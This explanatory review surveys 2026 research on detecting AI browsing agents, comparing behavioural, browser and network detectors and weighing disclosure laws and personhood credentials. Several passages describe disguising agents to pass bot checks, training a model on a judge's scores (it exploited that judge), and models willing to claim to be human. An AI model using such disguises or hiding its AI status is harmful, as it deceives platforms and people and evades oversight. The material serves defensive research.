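For each record, the researchers calculated 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores, and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour. They trained a detector on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. It had to say whether a record came from a person or from one of the seven agents, and if so which one. In a second experiment, they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over the eight possible answers:

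| Features | All tasks in training | Tested on new forum task | Tested on new flight task | Tested on new shopping task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The browser features did worst because they mostly describe the computer. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical, and the detector labelled all three as Atlas. Most of its mistakes therefore came from confusing one agent with another. No student's browser looked the same as an agent's, but the students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in data centres. If a student had run Claude for Chrome on her own laptop, its browser might have looked just like hers. Wang and colleagues warn that such overlaps could well occur in practice.

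Agents and people differed much more in their behaviour. The students typed unevenly, with noticeable gaps between keys. The agents either entered a whole text at once or pressed keys far faster than a person can. They scrolled in sudden jumps, and their pointers appeared where they clicked without first crossing the screen. This is because automation software can tell a browser to click a button without anyone moving a mouse.

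Some signs that one might expect to identify agents did not work. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students. Skyvern would type a text, delete all of it and type another version, perhaps because the model had suggested several. On average, ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students.

The near-perfect scores depended on familiar tasks. When the detector used only behaviour, F1 fell as low as 0.63 on a new task. Confusing Comet with Atlas also lowers F1, so readers cannot tell from the score how many people the detector mistook for agents. Adding the browser features prevented most of the drop, but the same computers appeared in all three tasks, so the detector may have recognised the computers.

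Later evidence suggests that detectors can still tell people from agents on new tasks, even when agents are hard to tell from other software. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) analysed 720 visits in which 12 people, three agents and six simple bots did three shopping tasks. Four detectors averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they had not trained on. They recognised all 24 human visits in the test, and their only errors were between bots and agents. However, those 24 visits came from at most 12 people, and the new tasks also involved shopping.

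*FP-Agent* is also limited by its number of students. The main test included about 109 of their records, and the detector with both kinds of features classified all of them correctly. Even if the records were independent, this result would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, which could wrongly flag many people on a site with few agents. The records were not independent, since each student supplied about ten, and an ordinary random split would put some of a student's records in training and others in the test.

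Undergraduates on their own computers are also easy to recognise as people. Someone whose password manager fills in a form enters whole texts at once, like an agent. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may hardly move the pointer, and someone on a phone has no pointer. A detector trained on students at laptops could mistake any of these people for an agent.

### Why Cloudflare caught only one

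Wang and colleagues then switched on two of Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent the seven agents back to their website. Cloudflare stopped Manus, but the other six finished their tasks, even though it blocked some requests from the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent. Manus is in Cloudflare's public directory of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably recognised it from its declared identity rather than its behaviour.

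Comparing the researchers' detector (seven out of seven) with Cloudflare's free controls (one out of seven) is unfair, because the detector had trained on the same agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and Cloudflare has to avoid blocking real customers on millions of sites. The researchers did not test its paid products. Still, the result is a useful warning to website owners who expect the "Block AI Bots" switch to keep browsing agents out.

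Cloudflare has since added Precursor, a system that monitors visitors' behaviour. In *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the company announced on 13 July that it was rolling the system out to all customers. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that it records pointer movements and typing rhythm, but not which keys a visitor presses, and assesses this behaviour over the whole visit. They argue that modern bots can seem human in short bursts but struggle to keep it up. That is plausible, but their announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many of the other six agents Precursor would catch.

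Watching a whole visit delays the site's decision about whether the visitor is an agent. In *FP-Agent*, a detector that used only behaviour needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best accuracy, and most of the agents had finished their task by then. Adding browser features cut this to about one minute. A site that wants to stop an agent before it posts or buys something may have to decide on less evidence.

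### Evidence from the network

A website can also examine how a visitor's computer connects to it, even before the visitor clicks anything. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined this evidence with data on visitors' behaviour. They first published the study in June and have since updated it with newer models. Six agents each visited a site with seven test pages 30 times, and 30 people each visited it once. The study also included three traditional crawlers for comparison.

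The pages were designed to reveal differences in how agents read a website. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel. Another had a quiz whose answer buttons had misleading names in the page's code. In each round of testing, the researchers kept one person and one visit by each agent out of the training data, so the detector was never tested on a person it had trained on. In this respect, the test was stricter than the one in *FP-Agent*.

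| Evidence | Accuracy overall | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| How the browser sets up a secure connection | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Technical details sent with each request | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four | 100% | 1.00 |

Behaviour could distinguish Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from one another, but network evidence could not, because their connections looked almost identical. Network evidence did seem to identify people well, but all 30 participants had used the researchers' own laptop to protect their privacy, so the detector may have learned to recognise the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could give away a visitor's computer or network, the F1 score for identifying people by their secure connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the score based on behaviour remained perfect.

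The perfect score may not hold on other sites. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their visits, while the people had instructions to complete every page. Because the behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened, the missing page may have been enough to tell these four of the six agents from a person. That clue would not help on a site where visitors go where they like. With only 30 people, the data are also consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 10%.

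Fayolle and colleagues built a detector that was almost as accurate without using behaviour. It combined network addresses, connection details and browser features, and identified the right kind of visitor 99.3% of the time. With browser features alone, it was right 93.1% of the time. Unlike in *FP-Agent*, the people and the locally run agents used the same machines, so the detector could not succeed just by telling one computer from another. An agent evidently changes some details of the browser it controls. But the "people" were the researchers, using two Linux computers, so the study could not measure how often a stranger's unusual browser would look like an agent's.

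### How few features are enough

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, July 2026) examines how little a website needs to record to detect an agent. The researchers first tested four detectors, trained only on people and older kinds of bot, on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors misclassified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth identified all 1,025 as automated, but the researchers think it did so by luck, through features such as missing scroll events.

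When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third category, every detector they tried caught all the agents. They attribute the earlier failures to the lack of a third label. The new examples of agents probably mattered more, since the researchers accept that a two-way detector would also catch agents if trained to count them as bots. Such a detector could not tell agents from simpler programs, and that distinction matters to a site that wants to admit a customer's shopping agent and keep scrapers out.

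The researchers then tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five features out of 17. Two features were enough to catch every agent: how often the mouse reported a movement, and how the pointer reached the places where it clicked. When a detector using these two features labelled a visitor an agent, it was right 99.4% of the time. It took five features to separate people, bots and agents from one another with an F1 of 0.99.

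Using one feature alone, the detector also identified every agent, but only because it labelled everyone an agent, and two-thirds of those labels were wrong.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their detector recognises the automation software rather than the AI that directs it. They had expected agents to be identifiable by their pauses while the model computed the next step, but the detector did not need the features designed to measure these pauses.

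The data leave some doubt about how large the difference is. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, with no typing or scrolling, while Claude did ten varied tasks. Removing the features most affected by this mismatch did not change how well agents were detected. But different systems recorded the human and Claude sessions, and the number of mouse movements in a recording depends partly on how the system records them. The bots were also simulated, and Claude was the only agent tested.

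The studies by Wang, Kang and Choudhary and their colleagues all found that visitors' actions on the page separated current agents from people almost perfectly, as long as the detector had trained on the same agents. They also attribute much of the difference to how the software carries out an action. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that actions on the page can also reveal which of 14 models is directing an agent, with an F1 of up to 0.96. Detectors may therefore be telling agents from people by how the automation software acts, while the model's choices help to identify the particular agent.

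None of the three studies tested its finished detector on a previously unseen agent. The detector in *FP-Agent* has to give every visitor one of eight labels, so it would mislabel a new agent as either a different agent or a person. In Choudhary and colleagues' first experiment, most of the detectors let through about a third of the sessions when a new kind of visitor arrived.

### Puzzles that record how people solve them

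A site can set visitors a task rather than only observe them. Traditional CAPTCHAs check only the answer, which AI can now often get right. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* that such puzzles can still work if they measure how the visitor reaches the answer. Three of the four researchers work at Proof of Human, a company with an interest in that conclusion.

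The researchers gave 30 short tasks, most of them from psychology experiments, to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent did the full set 50 times. Two of the tasks were CAPTCHAs in which the player selects pictures or parts of a picture. People and agents were equally accurate on these, but they clicked on the squares in different orders. In another task, players drew repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks, and the researchers measured, for example, how often a player stayed with a deck after a win or left it after a loss.

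The two approaches can be compared by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 tasks where agents scored about as well as people, the results alone gave an average AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.88 for the way of solving the task.

An AUC of 0.88 is a strong result for a task that takes less than a minute, but it is too low for a website to rely on a single puzzle. If the detector's scores for people and for agents follow bell curves of the same width, a site willing to turn away 5% of people would catch only about half of the agents. Several puzzles in a row would work better, but they would annoy visitors.

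Many of these puzzles' measures depend on what the visitor chooses, such as which card to draw next, and not on how the software clicks. This gives them an advantage over watching the mouse, because they might still work if automation software began to move a pointer as people do. But all three models were more than a year old by late 2026, and newer ones may make different choices.

### Agents that try to pass as people

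The agents in *FP-Agent* and in Kang and colleagues' study were completing tasks that didn't require them to look human, but a malicious actor might want an agent to pass as a person. The sources contain some evidence on how well agents can be disguised, and it is mixed. Fayolle and colleagues found that settings advertised as hiding an agent often made it easier to detect, because they left the browser's details inconsistent.

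Agents can also be made to behave more like people. Choudhary and colleagues' detector still caught all 1,274 sessions in which the researchers had done this, but all of those sessions used the automation software whose traces the detector relies on. Rmus and colleagues trained models to imitate people on three of their tasks, and their detector accepted the most humanlike kind as human in 66% of runs, compared with 20% or less for ordinary agents. That figure fell to 20% when the models faced a task they had not trained on. A site that keeps changing its puzzles may therefore still be able to detect such agents for a while, but the evidence for this comes from only three tasks.

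Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss much of the misuse that investigators have documented. The romance-scam bot that Anthropic found on Telegram wrote replies for people to send, and the Zurich researchers reviewed their AI comments before posting them. When a person copies a model's words into a chat window, the mouse movements are human, so the detector would not flag them. It would also flag harmless agents, such as one booking a train ticket for its owner.

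## The detection research that is still needed

Detectors of browsing agents have done best in easy conditions. The agents didn't try to hide, the researchers had often built the website, and a few dozen people represented all human users. Studies still need to test detectors without these advantages, and to count the people they wrongly flag as carefully as the agents they catch.

### Disguised agents and new agents

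Although Choudhary and colleagues caught every disguised agent they tested, other researchers' disguises have worked better. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) that an agent they had built to seem human passed every bot check they tried, although the timing between its actions remained a clue. On phones, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues found in *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) that detectors almost always recognised ordinary agents but often did worse after the researchers disguised the agents. A near-perfect score against ordinary agents is therefore poor evidence that a detector will catch disguised ones. Future tests should record whether a disguised agent still finishes its task, as Zhu and colleagues did, because a disguise that ruins the agent's work poses little threat.

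Some disguised agents will belong to honest people. Zhu and colleagues point out that many apps depend on advertising, which agents skip, so their owners have a reason to block agents. When the Doubao Mobile Assistant, a Chinese phone agent, began doing tasks across several apps, WeChat and other platforms restricted many users' accounts. People who only want an agent to run errands may therefore want it to look human too, and detecting a disguised agent doesn't reveal what it is being used for.

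A detector will also encounter agents that did not exist when its developers trained it. Researchers could study this without collecting new data, because Wang and colleagues have published all the data from *FP-Agent*. They could train a detector on six of its seven agents, test it on the seventh, and repeat this for each agent. Because some of the agents resemble each other, a fair test would leave out similar ones together. The detector should also be able to output "unknown".

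The behaviour of an agent that detectors already recognise can change. In the forum task, the researchers told the agents to type with individual keystrokes instead of pasting. Only Claude for Chrome, which had filled in whole fields at once in the other tasks, switched. If one line of instructions can alter a behavioural trace that much, a software update can too. Detector developers should retest their tools after each major agent release and publish how quickly accuracy falls.

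### Behaviour over weeks

Most of the agents in *FP-Agent* finished within three minutes, but a romance-baiting scam lasts weeks or months. The simulated conversations Pi and colleagues used to study manipulative assistants were even shorter, with at most one extra exchange. None of the detection studies described here followed the same accounts for weeks.

A long record could make up for weak clues. Suppose one account in 100 is an agent, and each week an account behaves in a way that is twice as likely for an agent as for a person. After one week, the chance that it is an agent is only 2%. After ten weeks it is 91%, if each week is independent evidence. Often the weeks won't be independent. A nurse on night shifts, for example, posts at odd hours every week, so ten weeks of odd hours are almost no more evidence of an agent than one.

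Accounts can also change hands, as they did in the scam companies and the "Date Bait" network, so a single label for the whole account would be wrong part of the time. Researchers could ask volunteers to let an agent take over their accounts on randomly chosen days, then measure how soon a detector flags the switch. The delay matters as much as the final accuracy, because a correct result doesn't help a victim who has already paid.

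### Data from real platforms

Researchers often test detectors on existing datasets of accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which describes a detector for social media accounts run by language models, used two public datasets, Fox8-23 and BotSim-24. Such datasets make detectors easy to compare, but they become outdated quickly, and a detector that scores well on them may not work as well on the accounts on a platform today.

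Platforms have fresh records but usually don't know which accounts are agents. A detector trained on accounts a platform has already banned learns to find more agents of the kind the platform was already catching. To avoid this, a platform could let researchers run known agents among users who have agreed to take part. It could also pick accounts at random and check each one thoroughly, for example in person. If it checked 1,000 accounts and found ten agents, the true share would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Most platforms do not publish even a rough estimate like this.

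European law can permit such experiments. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) exempts systems used only for scientific research from the duty to disclose that they are AI. Its example is a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in speech. Research ethics rules still apply, and the Reddit experiment showed how people react when researchers do not ask for their consent.

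### Half of those flagged may be people

A platform needs to know its base rate because the meaning of a flag depends on it. Suppose a website receives a million visits, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of agents with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 agents. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 people, so about half of those flagged are people. In general, the share of flagged visits that really come from agents is

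*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of agents the detector catches and *f* is its false positive rate. The same detector gives very different results on different sites:

| Share of visits from agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

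If agents made 1% of visits, a site that banned every flagged visitor would ban more people than agents. At 10%, most bans would be correct, but the site would still turn away people on 9,000 visits, so automatic bans would be hard to justify without a quick way to appeal.

Asking flagged visitors for more proof does less damage. Suppose the site gives them a puzzle that 98% of people and 20% of agents pass. At the 1% base rate, the site would block 7,600 agents and 198 people, so 97% of those blocked would be agents. However, 2,400 of the 10,000 agents would get through, because the detector would miss 500 and another 1,900 would solve the puzzle. The pass rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people the detector mistakes for agents are no worse at puzzles than anyone else.

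Real base rates are hard to find. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. That figure includes crawlers that openly identify themselves, so it is a poor guide to the share of agents among, say, a dating site's new members.

A site that wants 99% of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1% needs a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one person in 10,000. Current studies are far too small to show this. If a detector makes no mistakes about *n* independent people, its true false positive rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 1% therefore takes 300 people, and supporting 0.01% takes 30,000, while *FP-Agent* had 56.

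Developers can make a detector miss fewer cases by having it flag someone on less evidence, but this usually leads to more false accusations. The method that Pi and colleagues tested made almost no false accusations but missed 73% of manipulative assistants when it had to answer yes or no. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 instead, and the researchers set a low threshold for flagging, it missed 20%. A study should report both kinds of error at several thresholds so that each site can choose one.

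### Who gets flagged, and who checks

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher one for a small group. Suppose 2% of a site's users navigate by keyboard because of a disability. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of them and 0.4% of everyone else has an overall false positive rate of about 1%, yet 60% of the people it wrongly flags are these keyboard users. If errors fell at random, a daily visitor would face an extra check three or four times a year, but someone whose way of using a computer confuses the detector might face one on most visits. The same people might also fail the extra check, for instance if it required them to drag a puzzle piece with a mouse.

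Older people may move a pointer slowly or hesitate before clicking. People writing in a second language may stick to common words and phrases, which a detector that measures predictability could mistake for machine writing. The studies described here do not measure how often detectors mistake people in these groups for agents, although Zhu and colleagues did include middle-aged and elderly people in their phone data. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1% for a particular group, researchers would need to test about 300 people from that group without a mistake, so they would have to recruit for it deliberately.

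Many platforms would want a person to review flagged cases before banning anyone. At five minutes each, reviewing the 19,400 flagged visits in the example would take about 1,600 hours per million visits. It is also unclear whether the reviewer would improve the result. People can ask questions that software would not generate, and software can measure timing and word patterns that people overlook. But a reviewer who sees the software's score may simply agree with it, or may override it when it is right.

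An experiment could use the same cases to compare how well agents are detected by people alone, software alone, people who see the software's score, and people who question the account before seeing the score. The score should be badly wrong in some cases, and agents should be about as rare as they are in real reviewers' work. In most Turing-style tests, half of the candidates are machines, which is poor preparation for reviewing accounts when nearly all of them belong to people.

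### Training an agent on a judge's scores

A developer can use a detector's score directly as the reward when training an agent. The older form of this idea is adversarial imitation learning, in which one model learns to distinguish recordings of people from an agent's behaviour, and the agent earns reward whenever that model classifies its behaviour as human. As each improves, the other has to improve too. If the training works perfectly, the classifying model ends up doing no better than chance.

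Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to simulate the users of AI assistants, for purposes such as testing those assistants. A large language model served as the judge. It read a real person's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one from that person and one from the model in training. It rated from 1 to 7 which reply the person was more likely to have written, and the model in training learned to write replies that earned higher scores. In early experiments this model exploited the judge and came to seem more human than the people it was imitating, so the researchers stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5.

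They then recruited 360 people, who read a person's earlier messages and chose between a real and a generated reply. The table shows how often they picked the generated one:

| How the model learned | Chat with an AI assistant | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated people's replies | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded by the judge | 57% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 600 choices and has a margin of error of about five points. In chat, the judge's scores made replies more convincing than imitation alone or a reward for similar content did. On Reddit, they made replies more convincing than imitation alone did, but no more convincing than the reward for similar content did. The gains are modest, and participants judged a single reply and could not ask questions.

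The study still supports the concern about dual use, because training against a software judge made the replies more convincing to people, who had no part in the training. The model also had only 8 billion parameters. It did well on a second software judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a defender could not rely on switching judges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is "by construction well suited to impersonation". They think the benefits outweigh the risks, but call for watermarks and better detectors alongside such work.

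They have put their code online, as have *FP-Agent* and *Turing Test on Screen*. This seems clearly right for *FP-Agent*, because its data describe ordinary agents and outsiders need them to test how well the detector works on an unfamiliar one. The case for publishing a working disguise is weaker, because defenders mainly need to know that a defence failed and what clues remain. Researchers could limit access to the disguised agent to people who build or test detectors.

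A platform can also keep its detector private. This kind of training needs many scores, so it becomes harder if the platform limits each account's attempts and never reveals the score. Secrecy helps most with behavioural traces, where an attacker doesn't know what the platform measures. It helps much less with text, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues needed only a general language model, not a platform's detector. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how many people the detector wrongly flags. As a reasonable compromise, independent testers could examine the private detector and publish its error rates, including those for older, disabled and non-native users.

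### Signed agents

If software can no longer tell disguised agents from people, websites could rely on proof of identity instead of behaviour. Honest agents can provide this proof through Web Bot Auth, by signing part of each request with their operator's secret key. The website checks the signature with a matching public key, which makes it hard for another program to impersonate the operator. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could serve a similar purpose by storing proof of who an agent is and what it may do.

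Leibo and colleagues also see a use for registered or cryptographic identities if an agent keeps running after its owner has died or can't be found. The identity would at least give a court or company something to act against when the agent causes harm.

Signing is cheap for a large company, but each website has to decide which signatures to trust, and small developers may struggle to get theirs accepted. Signing also works only if sites treat signed agents reasonably well, because even honest operators have a reason to stop if a site blocks or charges every agent that identifies itself. A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent, since people don't sign their requests either.

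### Duties to disclose

Some laws now require AI systems to identify themselves. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and companies that break its transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

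The Commission asks more of agents in its guidelines. They should disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for, and do so whenever someone asks what they are. This would be a real change, since most of the models Wynne tested were willing to claim to be human. AI characters in a single-player game are exempt if it is obvious that no person could be taking part. An agent that poses as a player and chats with others in an online match would presumably have to identify itself. The Commission approved the text in July, but the guidelines apply only once it formally adopts them in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The duty in Article 50 does not depend on that step.

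The duty to identify an AI system applies only when people interact with it directly. It does not apply if a person reviews an AI's reply and sends it as their own. The romance-scam bot on Telegram worked this way, so it might be exempt. Developers who publish only a model, without building a system around it, also have no duty under Article 50. A gang that turned such a model into an agent would presumably count as its provider, so the gang would be responsible for telling its victims they were talking to an AI.

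California's bot law is older and narrower. It took effect in July 2019, gives individuals no right to sue under it and exempts online platforms, according to Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote in an election. The law doesn't seem to cover a bot that only makes friends, or one that argues about social issues unrelated to an election. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) notes that the law's drafters were mainly worried about commerce and politics, and that generative AI has since led to many more bots. A bill to widen the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in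 committee in August 2025.

In September 2026, a California bill on customer-service chatbots was waiting for the governor's signature, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a state law taking effect in 2027 will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots.

Labelling AI agents is a small burden for honest companies, though people may stop noticing the labels if they see them everywhere. Criminals have no reason to comply, because someone already committing fraud risks little more by breaking a labelling rule, and the fraud may depend on the victim believing that a person is writing. The rule could even help criminals slightly if people come to assume that anything without a label must be human.

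### Proof of personhood

A site that asks for the personhood credentials Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024 treats an account as a person's only if the account shows proof. The site therefore doesn't need to detect agents or trust them to identify themselves, and a malicious actor gains nothing by not disclosing an agent. Each credential holder has a different pseudonym on each site but always the same one on any given site, so nobody can open a second account there unnoticed, and sites can't combine their records to work out who someone is.

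Requiring a credential would move the burden from agents to people. Everyone would need one, including people without identity papers, people who live far from an issuing office, and people with good reason to fear whoever runs it. Someone whose credential was stolen could be shut out of many services at once. A site could ease this burden by making the credential optional and limiting what accounts without one can do, such as how many strangers they can message in a day.

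Criminals could get round the scheme by renting credentials, much as the Russian poker group recruited real people to open its accounts. Someone posing as 1,000 neighbours would need to rent credentials from 1,000 people, but a romance scammer would need only one person's.
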